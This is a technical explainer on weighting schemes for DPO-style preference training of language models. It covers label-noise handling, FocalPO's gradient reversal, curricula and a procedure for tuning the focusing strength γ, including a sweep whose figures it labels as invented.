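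Luo and colleagues also prove that their estimates become accurate as the data grow, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. They assume that margins are a linear function of a fixed number of features, that each label is either fully reliable or reversed, and that preferences become more one-sided as the dataset grows. The initial DPO fit must also point in the right direction, and errors that depend on the content can prevent this. For example, if raters often reward length by mistake, the first fit may learn that bias, and the method may then rate the correct labels as unreliable.

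In simulations where only clear-cut labels were flipped, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. Results were much weaker when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. PLC-DPO, a rival method, gives every pair some weight on the reversed label.

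| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The method resists random label errors well even though it identifies them unreliably. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others, so when 10% of labels were flipped, roughly three-quarters of its flags were on unflipped labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, but some of the original labels may have been wrong.

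The language-model experiment also falls outside the guarantees. With its settings, w can't fall below about 0.54, so the method reduces the influence of flagged labels but never reverses them. This is sensible when at least half the flagged labels are correct. But correct, difficult pairs then lose most of their influence along with the mislabelled ones, so a good win rate doesn't show which kind of pair was harmful.

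### Observations that would separate the cases

To find out whether the misranked pairs in a dataset are mislabelled, too hard or informative, one can examine those with a negative margin. The margin should be computed with models that didn't train on the pair, as Gao and colleagues do. Pairs for which only the raw order is wrong belong in a separate group, because the loss may be the cause.

| Observation | Wrong label | Too hard for this model | Informative |
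|---|---|---|---|
| Several new raters compare the responses | Most reject the label | Most confirm it | Most confirm it |
| The same model trains on more pairs of this kind | Held-out margins stay negative | Held-out margins stay negative | Held-out margins rise above zero |
| A larger model trains on the same data | Held-out margins stay negative | Held-out margins rise above zero | Held-out margins often rise above zero |
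| Training leaves these pairs out | Results improve | Results improve for this model | Results get worse on the relevant skill |

New ratings should come before the other tests, because a systematic labelling error can look informative in those tests. If raters consistently reward length, a larger model or one trained on more data will learn that rule too. A random sample of 200 hard pairs would estimate the share of wrong labels to within about 7 percentage points. If five raters judge each pair and each independently makes mistakes 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong on about 6% of pairs. Mathematics and translation pairs need raters with the relevant skill, or the corrected labels will be unreliable on the same pairs that are hard for a small model.

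The last test needs a measure for each skill the data are meant to teach. An evaluation based only on chat would not have shown Mistral's drop on GSM8K. The test should also compare leaving out the hard pairs with leaving out the same number of random pairs, since shorter training can change the results by itself.

If the new raters split almost evenly, the pair fits none of the columns. Its label records one side of a real disagreement. Discounting the pair as an error would sharpen the model's preference, as expected from the balance of gradients.

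## How to choose the strength of the weight

The focusing strength γ sets how quickly a factor such as p^γ shrinks as the model ranks a pair worse. Liu and colleagues fixed γ at 0.05 for both their models to avoid overfitting its value, and they expect a thorough search to improve their results. Such a search would have to exclude large values, because a large γ makes FocalPO push some misranked pairs further in the wrong direction.

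### Where FocalPO's gradient reverses

In FocalPO's gradient weight, p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p), only the last factor can turn negative. It does so when log p falls below −1/γ, so the gradient changes sign at

p = exp(−1/γ), which is the margin u = −log(exp(1/γ) − 1).

The loss peaks at this point. Below it, the loss falls as p falls, so training reduces the loss by making the model more confident in the wrong order. The last two columns give the weights at u = −3 for FocalPO and for a detached p^γ. DPO's weight at the same u is 0.95.

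| γ | p at the reversal | Margin at the reversal | FocalPO's weight at u = −3 | Detached weight at u = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | −20 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | −5.0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −1.9 | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.54 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.61 | +0.43 | −0.01 | 0.002 |

At γ = 0.05, ordinary training will never bring a pair to the point where the loss reverses and starts to favour the rejected response. At γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a pair reaches that point once the preferred response has lost about 19 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, which is less than a tenth of a unit per token for a 200-token answer. Every pair starts with a relative change of zero. When γ exceeds about 1.44, the reversal point is above zero, so the loss would favour the rejected response on every pair from the first step.

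Detaching the weight removes the last factor, leaving p^γ · (1 − p), which can't be negative. Like WPO, *AdaDPO* computes a coefficient for each pair from the tuned model's own probabilities and detaches it, but it does so to stop DPO from suppressing rejected responses faster than it promotes preferred ones.

With a detached weight, γ must still be below 1 for pairs with conflicting labels to have a finite balance point. Detaching the weight also makes the training loss useless for comparing runs with different γ. A pair at u = 0 contributes 0.69 to the weighted loss at γ = 0 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5, although the model has learned the same thing. These runs need a common metric, such as the unweighted DPO loss on held-out pairs or, better, a win rate.

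### What a small γ can take credit for

Among pairs with margins near zero, FocalPO's γ of 0.05 changes DPO's relative emphasis by only about 5%. Other settings can easily have larger effects. For Llama-3, Liu and colleagues tried four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ and reported each algorithm's best result. Even the two closest rates differ by 20%. When they compared emphasising correctly ranked pairs with emphasising misranked ones, they trained both weighted models at the same learning rate but ran DPO at its official settings. The gaps between those models and DPO could therefore partly reflect the learning rate.

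β is a second rival explanation, since FocalPO at γ = 0.05 sharpens disputed preferences about as much as a 10% cut in β. Chance is a third. Suppose the random seed alone makes win rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of four equally good runs will then score about 1.0 point above the true value on average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above it. A search over five values of γ and four learning rates would thus give the weighted method a lead of 0.8 points over a DPO baseline with only its learning rate tuned, even if γ did nothing. Giving both methods the same number of tries removes this advantage. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds, on prompts the search never used, also removes the inflation.

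*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to follow higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict, using a version of DPO whose target margin grows with the gap in priority. It reserves 1,000 of its 2,573 validation pairs for ranking configurations and uses the rest to monitor training. Only 297 of the 1,000 have a non-zero target margin, so the others test the tuned setting only indirectly. The sweep also fixes the learning rate and omits the easy-to-hard curriculum used in the final training. The best strength in the sweep may therefore not be the best one with the curriculum.

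### Changing the strength during training

Zhou and colleagues argue that no single γ suits a whole run, because the model's capacity to learn from a pair changes as it trains. Their method, DynamicFocalPO, focuses on correctly ranked pairs at first and gradually brings in harder ones. They report that it beats both DPO and FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, using the same two base models as Liu and colleagues. In their theoretical analysis, the schedule adapts an entropy regulariser over time. If the regulariser uses the entropy of p, as in FocalPO's appendix, the analysis doesn't show whether the model's outputs stay varied.

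Suppose a simple schedule of this kind lowers γ linearly from 0.5 to 0, with a detached weight. This example, which is not Zhou and colleagues' formula, illustrates the difficulties such a method faces.

| Progress | γ | Factor p^γ at u = 0 | Weight at u = −2 divided by weight at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| Halfway | 0.25 | 0.84 | 4.5 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 7.4 |

The schedule makes the factor strongest at the start, when every margin is zero and the factor only shrinks all updates equally, much like a longer learning-rate warm-up. By the time the margins have spread out, γ has fallen. The schedule ends as plain DPO, so pairs with conflicting labels drift back towards DPO's balance point if enough training remains. Showing that a gain comes from the schedule itself would require comparisons with a constant γ of 0.25, plain DPO with a longer warm-up, and the same schedule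 run in reverse.

Related methods use other schedules. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) trains on a mixture of labelled pairs and unpaired data. The coefficient on the labelled pairs starts at 1 and decays exponentially to their share of the data. This resembles DynamicFocalPO, except that the trusted data are those with labels rather than those that agree with the model. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) instead increases the strength of a token-level penalty from a minimum to a maximum, to avoid instability early in training. The increase is proportional to the fraction of training completed, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 2, a quarter of the increase has happened by the halfway point. Both schedules depend only on the step count, so they advance regardless of how much the model has learned.

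One can also leave γ fixed and order the data from easy to hard. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts pairs into a grid by the complexity of the prompt and the ambiguity of the preference, and compares four routes through it. According to its gradient analysis, finishing the simple prompts first mainly reduces variation in the direction of the updates, finishing the clear preferences first mainly reduces variation in DPO's weights, and a diagonal route reduces both at a similar rate. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues prefer to define difficulty by the rating gap because the ratings come with the dataset, while measures such as the DPO loss require extra computation.

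Ordering the pairs from easy to hard can separate them before the first update, which p^γ can't. But it leaves DPO's weight intact, so a mislabelled pair still gets up to full weight when its turn comes. Many runs also use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate to nearly zero by the end. In a single easy-to-hard pass, the hardest fifth of the pairs then receives only 1.3% of the total learning rate. This nearly leaves those pairs out, and leaving out hard pairs produced most of Selective DPO's benefit. To show that the order itself helps, a curriculum therefore also has to beat a run that simply drops the hardest pairs.

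Training on easy examples first isn't always best. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) derives the best order for a simplified learning problem, which can be easy, then hard, then easy again. In a test on cluttered images, this order beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. The study also optimises the order and the learning rate together, since the best choice of one depends on the other.

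*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning on 15 qualities, such as creativity and helpfulness, starting with the hardest. A short trial run estimates which qualities improve least or fluctuate most. Training then adds one quality at a time and keeps the earlier ones. It adds the next when recent rewards stay close to their best level so far, or when a time limit expires. On a small Qwen model, *STAGE* averaged 44.8 over 16 benchmark measures, 5.5 points above the best rival. It trains online and orders whole objectives, so this result can't settle the best order for preference pairs. The rule for adding qualities would carry over more easily. A designer could lower γ when the held-out margins stop changing, instead of at a preset step.

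### Weights that feed on the model's own rankings

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *TUR-DPO* against computing weights from the model being trained. Pairs the model already favours may then gain influence, which makes the model favour them more. They expect this loop to increase overconfidence and entrench errors. They argue this in an appendix without demonstrating it experimentally, but their description fits p^γ exactly.

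DPO's weight also depends on the model, but it increases when a pair falls behind, which helps the pair recover. A detached p^γ weakens this correction and, below u = log γ, reverses it, so a pair loses weight as it falls further. At γ = 0.5, a pair that slips from u = −1 to u = −4 drops from a weight of 0.38 to 0.13, while under DPO it would rise from 0.73 to 0.98. Updates on other pairs can cause such a slip, and the lower weight then makes recovery less likely. With a small γ, the reversal affects only badly misranked pairs, so it matters little at FocalPO's published setting but a good deal at strengths large enough to have much effect.

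TUR-DPO bases each pair's weight on uncertainty. A language model breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them, three times with slight variations. The pair counts as uncertain if the graphs disagree or if a separate verifier can't determine whether the claims are true. For an average uncertainty ū, the weight is 1.2/(1 + ū), limited to the range from 0.05 to 1. A pair with ū = 0.2 gets full weight and one with ū = 1 gets 0.6.

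Abas and colleagues recommend several safeguards, and some of them need changes before they can work with p^γ.

- **Bounds and a floor.** Their floor of 0.05 would hardly ever affect p^γ. At γ = 0.5 the factor falls that low only at u = −6, whereas a floor of 0.3 takes effect at about −2.3. They also derive a bound on how far the weights can shift the fitted margins when some labels are wrong. It is proportional to 1 minus the floor, so a floor of 0.05 tightens it by only 5%.
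- **A frozen or delayed copy of the model.** A frozen reference model is no use here, because every margin computed from it is zero. A moving average of recent versions does give margins, but it delays the loop without breaking it. Models tuned on other parts of the data, as in Gao and colleagues' measure of difficulty, would break it.
- **Signals from outside.** These include a verifier, a judge or new human labels. Chang, Sun and colleagues, in *GapPO*, likewise argue for a weight that reflects the size of the quality gap, so that responses scored 4.8 and 1.2 count for more than two with nearly equal scores. An outside signal prevents the loop but brings its own biases.
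- **An alarm.** Abas and colleagues suggest tracking the rank correlation between a pair's weight and the model's confidence, and treating a rise as a warning. For p^γ that correlation is always 1, since the factor is an increasing function of p. One could track instead how often new raters confirm the labels on the pairs with the least weight.
- **Randomised weights.** Shuffling the weights among the pairs in a batch keeps their average and spread but cuts the link to the margin. If the shuffled run does as well, the gain didn't come from choosing the right pairs.

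The results in *TUR-DPO* give only modest support to the weight itself. When Abas and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, their full method kept 89% of its score on GSM8K and DPO kept 81%. But the full method also rewards well-structured reasoning. With that reward switched off and no labels flipped, training with the weight scored 58.9 and DPO scored 58.7, although the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.101 to 0.091.

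### A procedure for choosing γ

It helps to run plain DPO first and record the distribution of the margin u at several points in training, on both training and held-out pairs, because this shows what a given γ would do. For example, if a tenth of the pairs lie below u = −1 and a tenth above u = 2 halfway through training, the factor p^γ at u = 2 is 1.06 times its value at u = −1 for γ = 0.05, 1.27 times for γ = 0.2 and 1.8 times for γ = 0.5. If β is 0.01 and nearly all margins lie within 0.2 of zero, even γ = 0.5 makes little difference, and the sweep over γ can wait until β has a better value.

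**Detaching and normalising.** In the earlier batch of 40 pairs at u = −2 and 60 at u = 2, a detached p^γ with γ = 0.5 cuts the misranked pairs' share of the total weight from 83% to 64%, and the total itself to 45% of DPO's. Dividing by the average factor, as Dr. DPO does, raises the total only to 64% of DPO's, because the pairs that lose most are those with the largest DPO weights. Rescaling the weights p^γ · (1 − p) so that their sum equals the sum of 1 − p restores the total fully. Optimisers such as AdamW adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, so they cancel much of a constant factor. They cancel less of a factor that changes quickly, so normalising is still worthwhile.

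β and the learning rate should be retuned for each value of γ. Testing four values of γ, including zero, with three values of β and three learning rates takes 36 runs. Each γ then gets nine runs, so none has a better chance of a good result through luck alone. The β values should include some low enough for plain DPO to match the sharpening that the largest γ produces. Otherwise the weight may do better only because it sharpens the model more than plain DPO did at the β values tested. A few runs with (1 − p)^γ would show whether the opposite emphasis works better.

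Training several models with new seeds, at the best β and learning rate for each γ, helps show whether a difference in scores comes from γ or from the seed. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.8. Three runs per γ would then be enough to detect a gap of 2 points, but a gap of 1 point would need about eight. Abas and colleagues use three seeds per setting.

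The strength of the weight is best chosen by looking at win rate and diversity together. Diversity can be measured by sampling perhaps 16 responses to each held-out prompt and comparing only the good ones. It helps to include groups of prompts that call for an exception to the usual style, because a strong p^γ weight may stop the model from making these exceptions while the overall win rate rises. It also helps to decide before the sweep how much diversity a point of win rate is worth, since it is easy to find a reason afterwards to choose whichever model scored highest.

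### An invented sweep

The figures below are invented. Each row averages five new runs at the best β and learning rate for that γ. The last column gives the effective number of different good answers among 16 responses. The standard error is 0.6 points for the win rate and 0.1 for the number of answers.

| γ (detached and normalised) | Win rate (%) | Different good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 31.0 | 5.2 |
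| 0.1 | 31.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 33.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 33.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 31.8 | 2.2 |

For a general assistant, γ = 0.2 is a better choice than γ = 0.5. The win rate is highest at γ = 0.5, but its lead of 0.4 points over γ = 0.2 is only about half the standard error of the difference, which is 0.85. The loss of diversity at γ = 0.5 is much larger than the noise, with more than a third of the different good answers gone. At γ = 0.2, the lead over DPO is 2.0 points, more than twice the standard error, and the model loses only 0.3 answers. Retuning β probably can't explain this gain, because the DPO row already uses the best β in the sweep. A run with shuffled weights is still needed to check that the gain comes from the margin.

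### Noisy labels, larger models and varied answers

If many labels are wrong at random, a larger γ is worth trying. The rest of the data will usually contradict the errors, so the model will misrank those pairs and a larger γ will give them less weight. One can test this by flipping another 10% of the training labels and repeating part of the sweep. If the best γ rises, the weight is helping against random noise. The test can't detect systematic errors, such as a consistent bias towards length. A larger γ would entrench these, so a check from outside the model should come before raising it. The same applies where the minority labels are real differences of opinion.

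For a larger model, the sweep should include lower values of γ, since Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs harmed larger models less. Copying γ from a small model is also risky because the same γ has a different effect when the margins are spread differently. Abas and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and expect larger ones to need their own tuning.

Tasks that need varied answers call for a minimum level of diversity, set in advance. A minimum of five good answers would leave a choice between γ = 0.1 and plain DPO in the invented sweep, and the 0.9-point difference between them is too small to settle it. If even γ = 0 falls short of the minimum, a smaller weight won't help, and increasing diversity will take a larger β, a separate entropy term or different data. For mathematics or programming, where users can check many attempts, the chance that at least one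 succeeds is a better criterion than the win rate of a single response. When users want one short factual answer, the diversity lost at γ = 0.5 matters less, but choosing it would still require a clearer lead in win rate.
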